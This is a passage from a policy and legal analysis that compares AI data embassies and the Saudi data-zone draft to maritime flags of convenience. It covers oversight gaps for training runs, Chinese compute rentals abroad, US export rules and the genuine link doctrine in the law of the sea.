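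At virtual hubs, the Saudi authorities could also act against particular content if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing it could constitute "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" or interference in another state's internal affairs. Unusually, this power extends to protecting other states, so a government that feared an attack from a model in a virtual hub could ask Saudi Arabia to intervene, and Saudi Arabia would have a legal basis for doing so without waiting for the guest state. It would have no duty to act, however, and because the power covers harm to states, it would be harder to use against a model that endangered only its users.

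Article 9 lets the Council of Ministers or its delegate end a treaty, agreement or approval to protect Saudi Arabia's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest state cease. Al Tamimi reports that private and extended hubs would then keep their privileges for the period set in the treaty, while virtual hubs would get a transition period, such as 120 days. Pinsent Masons says the 120 days would apply to hubs in general, and that the termination notice could set a longer period. Reed Smith's summary is closer to Al Tamimi's, since it gives either an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub.

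The transition is meant to give customers time to move their data. Four months might also be enough for a developer to finish a training run, or to copy the model to another country and continue there. If Saudi Arabia ended an arrangement because the guest state was failing to control a dangerous project, the project could continue under the foreign law during the transition. At a virtual hub, Saudi Arabia could still use its power against harmful acts. At a private hub, it would have to rely on the treaty, its narrow right of entry and a general clause that protects its security and sovereignty.

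These powers are considerable on paper, but Saudi Arabia has a reason to use them sparingly. Its customers would be paying for assurance that it will leave their data alone, and each intervention would make that assurance less credible to other customers.

### Stored content and training runs

The draft is easiest to apply to stored files. If a court in an approved state wants a company's emails, it orders the Saudi provider to produce them. The draft is harder to apply to a training run, in which the developer brings in text and software, uses the provider's chips and electricity for weeks or months, and leaves with the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.

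The text and software are clearly customer content, and the weights probably are too. According to Pinsent Masons, the Saudi definition covers software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer stores, transmits or processes. Finished weights are data that a customer stores. Bahrain's decree is more explicit because it mentions computational results.

The training run itself is the difficult part to regulate. A state might require developers to report any run above a certain size, or to test a half-trained model for dangerous abilities before continuing. Such rules govern what a developer does with the machines. The powers that CMS and O'Connell describe at virtual hubs mostly concern information, such as orders to produce or preserve content. The foreign state's powers of oversight and investigation, as Al Tamimi describes them, also concern only the customer's content.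 None of these summaries mentions a right for a foreign inspector to enter the data centre, count the chips or stop a computation.

Saudi law would presumably still apply to the provider, a Saudi company, and to its building, but the country has little AI law to enforce there. CMS's guide to Saudi AI law lists the official guideline on generative AI as non-binding. Each state could therefore leave a training run at a virtual hub to the other, the guest state because it has jurisdiction only over content and Saudi Arabia because the customer is foreign. The developer's home state could still regulate the developer directly if its law applied to conduct abroad.

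Private and extended hubs leave a smaller gap. They would host infrastructure and services as well as data, and the guest state's law would govern more of the operation. A guest state with rules on training could probably apply them to a training run in the hub. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, sees the hubs as a way for the EU's AI Act to apply on Saudi soil without a complicated procedure. An extended hub under the law of a strict EU state could then be better regulated than a neighbouring data centre. If the guest state had no rules on training, applying its law would leave training in the hub unregulated.

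### Which hubs could become open registries

A private hub has little in common with an open registry, because the guest state is its only user. The nearest maritime equivalent is a warship, which belongs to a state and is immune from inspection by other states. The risk is that a government could train a model for its own purposes on foreign soil, where few outsiders could inspect it. If oversight were lax, the guest state would be failing to police itself, and the host would have made that easier by giving up routine access.

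An extended hub is the strongest candidate for a flag of convenience if Clyde & Co's reading is right. If Saudi Arabia had a treaty with Portugal, and Tern, the Canadian developer from the earlier example, subscribed to an extended hub under it, Tern would be in much the same position as a foreign shipowner under the Liberian flag, with the hub's operator as the commercial intermediary. The treaty could prevent this by limiting customers to Portuguese companies or by requiring Portuguese inspectors to visit. The published summaries do not mention such conditions, so the protection would depend on what the two governments negotiated.

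The guest state would be mainly responsible for lax oversight in such a scheme, because it would have guaranteed the operator's compliance and might collect fees without checking that compliance. Saudi Arabia would share the blame if it approved the treaty knowing this and also gave the hub diplomatic-style immunity. A merchant ship loses much of its flag's protection when it enters a foreign port, but an extended hub with full immunity would keep its guest state's protection even though it stood permanently on foreign soil.

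Virtual hubs would admit far more customers, but each customer would remain under its own country's law. If Saudi Arabia had approved Canada, Tern would train under Canadian law, roughly as a ship on an ordinary national register sails under the law of its owner's country. Tern could avoid Canadian law by training through a company it had formed elsewhere. A small state could sell cheap incorporation to developers, as Liberia did to shipowners, and ask Saudi Arabia to approve its law.

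A guest state that wanted this business would supervise it loosely, as Liberia did with shipping. Guest states are at least as likely to neglect virtual hubs because they earn nothing from them and do not know who is using them. In both cases Saudi Arabia, which chooses the approved states, could be a lax host by approving states that have no means of supervising AI training.

### Who gains from a data zone

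Saudi Arabia hopes to gain investment, and guest states hope to gain computing capacity. According to the World Economic Forum, many countries lack the electricity, water, land and advanced chips for large data centres of their own. A government could rent space in a hub under its own law without paying for a whole facility in advance. This need for capacity explains the demand for private hubs better than it explains why a state would let foreign developers operate under its law.

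The sales pitch to companies is also quite unlike Liberia's. Clyde & Co and CMS both expect companies to value the hubs for letting them work abroad under familiar law and comply with rules on where data may go. Shipowners often registered in Panama to escape familiar law. If a hub's customers all wanted to keep their own strict law, the hub would gain nothing from hosting a lax guest state. The customers could change, however, if a few states imposed costly duties on AI training while others did not.

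Localisation rules, which require data to stay in the country, also limit the demand for data zones. In October 2026 the Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, proposed requiring local storage of personal data. Under that proposal, Saudi Arabia would invite other countries to send their data abroad while keeping its own people's data at home. The two policies are legally compatible, but if many other states followed SDAIA's example, the hubs would have less data to host. Developers training on non-personal data would be much less affected.

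Nighat criticizes Saudi Arabia and Bahrain as "sovereignty-sellers". Estonia built a data embassy to protect itself, whereas the Gulf states offer data embassies as a product. Nighat doubts that the buyers actually get sovereignty. Microsoft and other private firms helped Estonia with its system, and Saudi Arabia is building on agreements with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so a guest state's law could apply inside a data centre while American companies supplied the hardware and software. Nighat says this may be "sovereignty washing".

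The commercial motive resembles the one behind open registries, but the state selling access would not be the one supplying the law. Liberia sold shipowners its own law, whereas Saudi Arabia would sell territory and a promise not to apply its law, and the guest state's law would apply instead. Nighat is also mainly worried about governments losing control of their data to technology companies. Developers using a foreign law to avoid supervision are a separate problem, and solving one would not solve the other. For example, a guest state could own every chip in a hub and still fail to supervise the training done on them.

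The World Economic Forum comes closer to the maritime concern, warning that weak or incomplete laws could create loopholes that others might exploit. It favours digital embassies and has published a framework for them, so it has no reason to exaggerate the danger. The framework recommends independent audits, AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, and regular oversight, for instance by a joint commission of the two states. A commission with access to the site would do much to close the gap in the Saudi draft. But the framework is only a basis for negotiation, and host and guest states that both preferred light supervision could ignore it.

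### A fixed site in a war zone

A data centre depends on its host country in ways that a ship does not depend on its flag state. Saudi Arabia would control the land, the power supply and the cables. It would promise by treaty to safeguard connectivity and resources for private hubs, but a guest state would have no practical way to keep the machines running if Saudi Arabia broke that promise. The data centre would also depend on the United States, which can refuse export licences for the largely American chips.

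A ship's owner can also move it away from a war, but a data centre's owner cannot. In March 2026, during the Iran war, drones struck AWS data centres in the region. Nighat writes that airports came to a standstill, the stock market closed and businesses stalled. Placing the data centres under foreign law would not have protected them from the drones. Rachovitsa examines whether diplomatic status might legally oblige other states to spare a data embassy, but such a duty would protect the embassy only if an attacker respected it.

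The strikes gave governments a stronger reason to keep copies of their records abroad, and Nighat observes that interest in data embassies grew sharply with the war. But the strikes also made the Gulf a less convincing place to keep those copies. Estonia put its data embassy in a stable EU country, far from the adversary it feared, whereas Saudi Arabia and Bahrain have been presenting themselves as neutral ground in a region where data centres have now become targets.

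An AI developer that lost a data hall would lose expensive chips and probably months of access to computing power. It might not lose the model if it had regularly saved the partly trained weights in another country.

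## Chinese developers renting compute abroad

Like open registries, data zones need customers, and they would attract few if developers did not care about local law. There is almost no evidence from data zones yet on whether developers do. The best-documented case comes from ordinary data centres in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies have rented American chips that they could not import into China.

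The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. The restrictions cover the most powerful products of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Chinese companies make alternatives, but even the best are slower and use more electricity, according to *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, an article on the Polish technology site Telepolis.

### Three reported rentals

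Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data and planned to take finished models home. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. According to Asia Times, the Journal reported that this did not appear to break any law. The Malaysian government said it was checking the reports.

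Later that year the Journal described a deal in Indonesia in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented 32 Nvidia Blackwell systems with about 2,300 chips. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell these systems to China. Telepolis puts the deal at up to $100 million and adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

The third project is much larger. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with the South-East Asian company Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aolani said it was then operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4 percent of the project's reported $2.5 billion value, so most of those chips were still planned.

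ByteDance and Alibaba have also trained their main language models, Doubao and Qwen, in the region. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which relays the Financial Times, says they leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) identifies some of the hardware as Nvidia's H20, which the United States had stopped Nvidia from exporting to China that April.

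These accounts all go back to two newspapers, and the ByteDance story relies on unnamed sources. However, an estimate of the total suggests that the practice is common. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year. It estimated that about three quarters of this remote capacity would be in South-East Asia.

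### What American law allowed

A Chinese company needed an American licence to obtain advanced chips for its own data centre, even one outside China. Renting was treated differently because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies had relied on that view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

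The largest rentals may have been less clearly legal than the newspapers suggested. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that, in BIS's view, an older rule already required a licence to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, for example when that company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's capacity. An operator that bought chips for a single Chinese customer could have been subject to that rule.

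Renting also differs from smuggling, in which someone ships the chips to China illegally. The Decoder reports that Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in July 2025 to stop people from moving American chips onward, and that ByteDance's chips were to stay in Malaysia.

Malaysia applied its own law to the data centres, so it was not a lax host state in the sense of giving up that law, and no guest state was involved. It had no rule against renting computing power to a Chinese company and no obligation to make one. The gap was in American law, which still applied to the chips in Malaysia but did not clearly cover the people who used them remotely.

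### The American response

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled technology as well as shipments, according to Crowell & Moring. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress convenes, on 3 January 2027 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members of Congress also want stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill.

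BIS went ahead without the bill, and its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers of advanced chips to a foreign data centre now need a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which are older than Blackwell. All three rentals probably exceeded it, if the 300 servers in the first one held the usual eight chips each.

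The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's owner or operator may need a licence if it later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

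A court may have to decide whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, and then acted without one.

The United States is also pressing host states. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, so the requirement could affect the digital embassies that G42 offers there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

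On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities. Malaysia's trade ministry quickly had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A host state that depends on American chips has a strong reason to cooperate, even when its own law allows the business.

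### A legal advantage, but not lighter safety rules

Chinese developers moved work across borders because of a legal difference. The Indonesian deal is the clearest evidence, since the operator bought the chips for a customer who could not have imported them. In 2026 some developers were also negotiating to rent Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, in data centres outside China, according to Tom's Hardware.

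However, the developers went abroad for access to chips. None of these reports suggests that a developer chose Malaysia or Indonesia because officials there scrutinized model safety less. The companies remained under Chinese law, and any model they brought home would still have to meet China's rules for release. Shipowners mostly changed flags to escape the costs of their own country's law, whereas the Chinese developers were working around a foreign country's legal restrictions on their chip supply.

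Access to chips is also worth far more than relief from most safety duties. A company without good chips may be unable to train a competitive model, while testing a model and filing reports takes some time and money. The rentals therefore show that developers can send a training run abroad when the gain is large enough, but not how many would do so to avoid an audit.

### Power, capital and speed

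Unlike Chinese developers, American cloud companies can buy Nvidia's chips freely at home, yet they also build data centres in Malaysia. Analysts at the Malaysian bank Kenanga, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), expect them to build more there as they run into limits on construction in the United States. Data-centre projects in Malaysia have secured 12.3 gigawatts of electricity supply. For a company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection, that supply could matter more than any difference in AI law.

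Much of the construction is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. UA.News attributes this to Johor's relatively cheap electricity and its connections to international submarine cables. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2 percent of all approved investment. After the new American rule, a property consultant told The Straits Times that investors had become more selective but had not left.

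A guest state cannot offer any of these advantages. To attract foreign developers, it would have to find a host with spare power. Some developers would probably choose the site first and accept whatever law came with it, so they could end up under a lax guest state's law without seeking it. The regulatory result would be much the same as if they had sought it.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

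Developers have also warned that they would leave a jurisdiction because of its AI rules, which is closer to what shipowners do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. That September the company announced an office in Dublin.

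Meta carried out part of its warning. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, although people there could still use products that others had built with them. Meta's dispute with European regulators was mostly about training on personal data, and the company kept doing business in Europe.

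In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so the warning was never properly tested. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

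A company can gain from such a warning without meaning to carry it out, because legislators may weaken the rule. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes how companies and countries can act strategically in the contest over AI rules. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* explains that companies are held back by their headquarters, managers and shareholders, and by the business they need to do in the major economies. A shipowner could change flags and keep all of these, but a developer that stopped selling in the EU would lose its customers there.

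Training in a data zone would be a smaller step than either move OpenAI warned about. The company could keep its staff in San Francisco and its customers in Europe, and send only the computation abroad. The failed threats are therefore weak evidence that developers would keep training in a state if its rule applied only to training on its territory.

### Whether states should compete for developers

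A July 2025 essay on the site Human Progress recommends "flags of convenience" for AI to give developers more choice of jurisdiction, and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as candidates. It argues that governments, like restaurants, serve people better when their customers can go elsewhere, and that regulation often protects established companies. It also notes that the American share of the world's shipping capacity fell from 50 percent in the 1950s to 0.57 percent, and asks whether licensing could cause a similar decline in American AI.

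There is a serious argument for letting developers choose between jurisdictions. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, and if several states try different ones, others can learn from the results. A badly designed rule also does less damage if developers can leave. Competition between states need not always favour weak rules. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) notes that suitable regulation could encourage people to use AI and give companies more legal certainty, so a state might attract developers by regulating well.

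The essay's own examples are less convincing. Most of the advantages it lists are low taxes, quick company formation and good infrastructure, which a state can offer alongside strict safety rules. Estonia is an EU member, so the AI Act applies there. Crew wages also contributed a good deal to the decline of the American fleet.

A bigger problem is that the people harmed by a model may live far from the state that chose the rules. Someone whose hospital is attacked with the help of a carelessly tested model had no say in where it was trained, and couldn't have avoided the harm by refusing to use it. The permissive state would collect the investment or fees while other countries bore much of the damage, so it would have little reason to tighten its rules. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, compares this competition for investment to flags of convenience and expects at least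 some race to the bottom.

Larger states could join that race because they fear that China or the United States will dominate AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that remove safety oversight for this reason and argues that the security risks call for stronger regulation. If he is right, a lax guest state could do damage even without attracting many developers, because companies could cite it when lobbying against rules at home.

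The two sides are partly talking about different rules. When states compete on corporate tax or how quickly a company can be formed, the outcome mostly affects the developer and its host state, and other countries can live with it. But competition over whether developers must test a model for dangerous abilities affects people in every country where someone can use it.

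## The genuine link requirement at sea and in data zones

When a guest state is lax, much of the harm may fall on people elsewhere, so other states may want to stop developers from using the law of a country they have no tie to. Since 1958, the law of the sea has similarly required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. This requirement has done little to limit open registries because the treaties in force neither define the link nor specify what happens when it is missing.

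### How the link lost its sanction

The idea that a ship should have a genuine link to its flag state is older than the open registries. In the 1890s the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers, proposed that ships should fly a state's flag only if its nationals owned and controlled them. According to *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025), the proposal had no immediate effect, and states went on setting their own conditions for registration.

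The growth of the Panamanian and Liberian fleets after the Second World War revived the question. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts treaties, proposed that states remain free to set their own conditions, but that a genuine link must exist for "recognition of the national character of the ship by other States". A common suggestion was to define the link by majority ownership, but the commission found that national practice varied too much and left the term undefined. Its draft still implied a sanction, since other states could decline to recognise a flag without a link.

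Governments removed that sanction at a conference in Geneva in 1958. A committee had voted by a large majority to keep the clause on recognition, but two weeks later the full conference deleted it at the request of El Salvador, which thought it violated state sovereignty. No other delegation commented. Article 5 of the resulting Convention on the High Seas requires a genuine link and adds that the flag state must, in particular, exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships.

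The French jurist Gilbert Gidel told the conference that each state could choose its own criteria for granting its flag, but that every state's criteria had to result in effective control of the ship. On this view, it does not matter who owns a ship or where its crew comes from, provided the flag state effectively controls it.

In 1960 the International Court of Justice left the genuine link requirement unclarified in a case about the safety committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). At least eight of the committee's fourteen seats had to go to the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia and Panama ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, but the member states elected neither. Opponents argued that the ships on the two registers did not really belong to those countries. The Court advised, by nine votes to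 five, that registered tonnage was the correct measure and that the members had not followed the organisation's founding treaty. It found no need to examine the genuine link, so Liberia won without having to show any tie to its ships.

Liberia had told the Court that a seat on the committee was "an assumption of responsibility" for its ships and the people on board. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho takes this as a sign that the leading open registries disputed the ownership test but accepted the duty of control.

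The 1982 law of the sea convention repeats the genuine link requirement in Article 91, on the nationality of ships, but moves effective control to Article 94, among the flag state's other duties. Because of this separation, lawyers could plausibly read the link either as a tie that must exist before registration, in addition to control, or as only another name for the duty to control a ship once it is registered.

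### The 1986 registration convention

Governments once tried to spell out the genuine link. According to Sturmey's *The United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships*, UNCTAD's shipping committee adopted a resolution in 1974 on the economic effects of having or lacking such a link. The negotiations that followed ended in 1986 with the convention itself.

UNCTAD's *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* (1986) covers ownership, crew and management. Under Article 7, a flag state must meet either the ownership condition or the crew condition, but need not meet both. For ownership, its law must include "appropriate provisions" for its nationals to own ships or shares in them. The convention sets no minimum share and requires only that the rules be sufficient for effective control. For crew, a "satisfactory part" of the officers and seafarers must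 be nationals or permanent residents. The state may consider whether enough qualified seafarers are available and whether its ships can operate profitably. It may also apply the condition to a whole company or fleet, so a ship could have an entirely foreign crew.

The management condition is also easy to meet. The shipowning company, or a subsidiary, must be established in the flag state or have its principal place of business there. Otherwise, a local representative is enough, which can be a company. The International Trust Company of Liberia had been providing this service for decades.

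The convention's definition of "owner" also benefits shell companies, because the owner is normally the person or company named in the ship register. A Greek shipowner who put a tanker in the name of a Liberian company could therefore argue that the owner was Liberian. Article 6 partly corrects this by requiring the flag state to ensure that at least those with a legitimate interest can easily identify who is accountable for running the ship. Article 10 adds that the state should ensure that those accountable can pay for damage to third parties, for instance through insurance.

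The convention never entered into force because too few states joined. It needed 40 states that together had at least 25 percent of world tonnage as of July 1985. An undated UNCTAD table lists 15 parties. By the tonnage figures annexed to the convention, those 15 states had about 17 percent of world tonnage. Liberia alone had about 15 percent, and each of the others had less than half a percent. Panama's accession would have met the tonnage condition, but the convention would still have been 24 states short.

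The terms probably explain much of the lack of interest. States that wanted to abolish flags of convenience would have gained little from conditions that a shipowner could meet with a subsidiary and a few local seafarers, and states whose shipowners were using open registries had no obvious reason to restrict them. Liberia, which then had the largest open registry, decided to join, which suggests that it expected to be able to comply.

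### The *Saiga* and *Virginia G* rulings

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a Hamburg court that hears disputes under the 1982 convention, had to decide what the link meant. Most of its early cases involved ships with weak ties to their flag states. Treves, then one of its judges, noted that the *Saiga*, *Camouco*, *Monte Confurco*, *Grand Prince* and *Volga* cases all concerned ships that had changed flags at least once and had only modest connections with the new flag state.

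The main ruling concerned the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea arrested it in 1997. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state, but had a Cypriot owner, Scottish managers and a Ukrainian crew. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality. It argued that Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator, so it could not carry out a flag state's duties.

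In its 1999 judgment in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, the tribunal rejected this argument. It first found that the wording of Article 91 did not settle whether another state may refuse to recognise a flag. It then reasoned from the drafting history that governments had kept the genuine link in 1958 but dropped the proposal to make it a basis for recognition. It also noted that Article 94(6) lets other states report poor control to the flag state. The tribunal concluded that the link exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration.

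Guinea-Bissau made a similar objection in the case of the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker it had seized in 2009, saying that neither the owner nor the crew was Panamanian. In 2014 the tribunal held that Article 91 sets no conditions that a state must meet before granting a ship its nationality, but that the state must afterwards control the ship effectively and make sure it follows generally accepted international rules. The tribunal was satisfied that Panama had done so.

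Under these rulings, a ship with no Panamanian owner, manager or sailor can have a genuine link with Panama if Panama supervises it properly. Panama breaches its duties if it neglects the ship, but another state that notices is only entitled to report the neglect to Panama.

### Whether other states may disregard a flag

The tribunal's reading has a practical defence. By Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's count, open registries have more than 70 percent of the world's fleet by carrying capacity. If any coastal state could reject a flag because the owner was foreign, it could stop most merchant ships. Foreign ownership is also a poor guide to how well a state supervises its fleet. The Marshall Islands have a good reputation as a flag state without the consulates, ports and navy that many people in the 1950s thought effective control required. A small state can rely on a few offices in shipping centres,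 reputable classification societies and its power to strike bad ships from the register.

One objection to reading the genuine link as only the duty of control in Article 94 is that it makes the link requirement in Article 91 redundant. A middle position avoids this problem. It holds that registration alone is not enough, but that each state can choose what makes the link real, such as ownership, crew or its ability to exercise jurisdiction.

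Cavalcanti de Mello Filho objects to a different part of the ruling, arguing that the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the exclusive jurisdiction that normally comes with it. In his view, a ship keeps its nationality and its right to fly the flag even if the flag state neglects it. But if the flag state is plainly unwilling to control the ship, other states need not recognize its exclusive jurisdiction and may act to protect their own rights. He would apply this to registries that knowingly shelter illegal shipping, not to ordinary open registries.

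He also reads the events of 1958 differently. Because El Salvador objected to conditions on granting nationality, he thinks the deletion protected registrations from challenge but left open what other states may do when a flag state exercises no control at all. Article 94(6) provides for reports but does not explicitly exclude other remedies.

The principle behind the genuine link requirement comes from an analogy with territory. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive rights over its territory come with a duty to protect other states' rights there. The legal scholar Herman Meyers applied the same reasoning to ships, and preferred to speak of a ship's "allocation" to a state rather than its nationality. A state may keep others from policing a ship the law has allocated to it only because it has undertaken to police the ship itself.

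The historical precedents support part of this argument. In 1826 Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because Greece could not control them, and in 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag because Switzerland had no coast from which to control or protect its ships. Both governments clearly thought they could disregard a flag for lack of control. However, both incidents predate the modern treaties by a century or more, and both concerned states that were unable to exercise control. The British order even described the Greek authorities as willing. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho wants states to refuse recognition when the flag state is unwilling to exercise control, and he regards ability as a poor test, so his precedents fit his proposal only loosely.

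He acknowledges that unwillingness is hard to prove. He therefore recommends that a state first send reports under Article 94(6) and then approach the flag state's government at a high level, since it may not know what a private company is doing in its name. His argument is respectable, but no ruling of the tribunal supports it. A state that boarded a registered ship on this basis would risk losing a case like the one Guinea lost.

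### IMO's guidelines on registration

International organisations have mostly followed the tribunal in emphasising control. At a July 2005 meeting on the genuine link, senior representatives of several organisations stressed the need to strengthen flag states' jurisdiction, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*.

More recent work has focused on fraud. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* describes a study group's report in April 2024 and a decision in March 2025 to draft guidelines by 2027. The committee approved the text early, in April 2026, partly because so many ships were flying flags that the supposed flag states had never granted. IMO counted 529 such ships in the year to April 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). In June, IMO sent its *Guidelines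 on the Registration of Ships* (2026) to governments and asked them to report how the guidelines worked in practice.

Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* reports that the guidelines recommend ways for registries to verify applications, keep accurate ownership records and oversee registration. No binding international framework regulates ship registration, and the guidelines do not create one. Open registries helped to write them, and LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) records that Liberia's registry administrator took part in the working group. Better ownership records could still make shell companies less useful, because a registry that checks who is behind a company can give that information to an inspector or a court.

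### A shell subsidiary in a virtual hub

Data zones raise a similar problem. Suppose that Tern, the Canadian developer from the earlier examples, forms a subsidiary, Tern B, in an imaginary state, B, which has no rules on AI training and offers cheap incorporation. Tern B has no employees and one director, supplied by a local agent. It rents capacity at a virtual hub in another imaginary state, H, whose law resembles the Saudi draft. H has approved B's law, so that law governs whatever Tern B stores and processes in the hub. Tern's engineers in Toronto run the training over the internet.

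Tern is a third-country developer managed from neither H nor B, but the hub's customer is formally a company from B. Whether anyone may look beyond that formal status depends on how the rules define the link between a customer and the guest state.

**Incorporation.** The weakest test would require only that the customer be a company formed in B. Under the Saudi draft, this is enough for a virtual hub. Tern B passes by sending the provider its certificate of incorporation. The test would exclude Tern only if it tried to rent the capacity in its own name and still use B's law, which it can avoid by forming a company in B.

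Incorporation has some value because it gives B's courts a company to which they can address orders. But Tern B owns almost nothing, so if B fined it, Tern could let it go bankrupt and form another company elsewhere.

**Ownership, staff and management.** A stricter test could require that B's residents own most of the customer's shares, that its directors make their decisions in B, and that most of the people running the training work there. Tern B would fail all three parts. To pass, Tern would have to move a real part of its business to B, which would probably cost far more than a shell company and might cancel out the benefit of lighter rules.

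Tern could try to imitate these ties. It could give a resident of B 51 percent of the shares while a contract reserved all important decisions, and the finished model, for the parent company. A local director could sign minutes written in Toronto. Staff would be harder to fake on a ship, where an inspector can count the crew and check their passports, than at the hub, because Tern's engineers need not be near the chips. The hub's access logs would show where they appeared to connect from, but Tern could route the connections through an office in B. It might be better to ask where the people who can start, change or stop the training run actually work, although an inspector would need documents from Tern to find out.

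The stricter test also wrongly treats ownership and staff as evidence of supervision, a mistake the tribunal avoided. A company founded and run by residents of B would pass even if B had never inspected a computer, while Tern B would fail even if B sent excellent inspectors to the hub every month.

**Capacity to inspect and sanction.** A third test would concern the guest state instead of the customer, and would come closest to the tribunal's idea of effective control. B would need an authority with legal power over training runs, staff who can understand the technical records, a right to enter the hub in H, a way to stop a run, and a penalty severe enough to matter to Tern.

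B might not have to be large or rich. It could hire specialist auditors, much as the Marshall Islands relies on classification societies, though it would have to check their work. To make sure penalties were paid, it could require a deposit, insurance or a guarantee from Tern's parent company before accepting the subsidiary. The 1986 convention recommended something similar for shipowners.

The right of entry is harder to arrange because the machines are in H. The published summaries of the Saudi draft don't mention such a right, so under a similar law B would need an agreement with H on entry, in addition to H's approval of B's law.

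B could also have the capacity to inspect without using it. It could employ ten inspectors and tell them to leave paying customers alone. The test would therefore have to consider B's record, such as how many large training runs it inspected in the past year and what changes it ordered developers to make. The test would also need a minimum set of rules. In the *Virginia G* case, the tribunal could measure Panama's control against generally accepted rules for ships. Without comparable rules for AI training, B's inspectors could visit every week and find no violations.

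The three tests give different results for the following customers.

| Customer and guest state | Incorporation | Ownership, staff and management | Capacity to inspect and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
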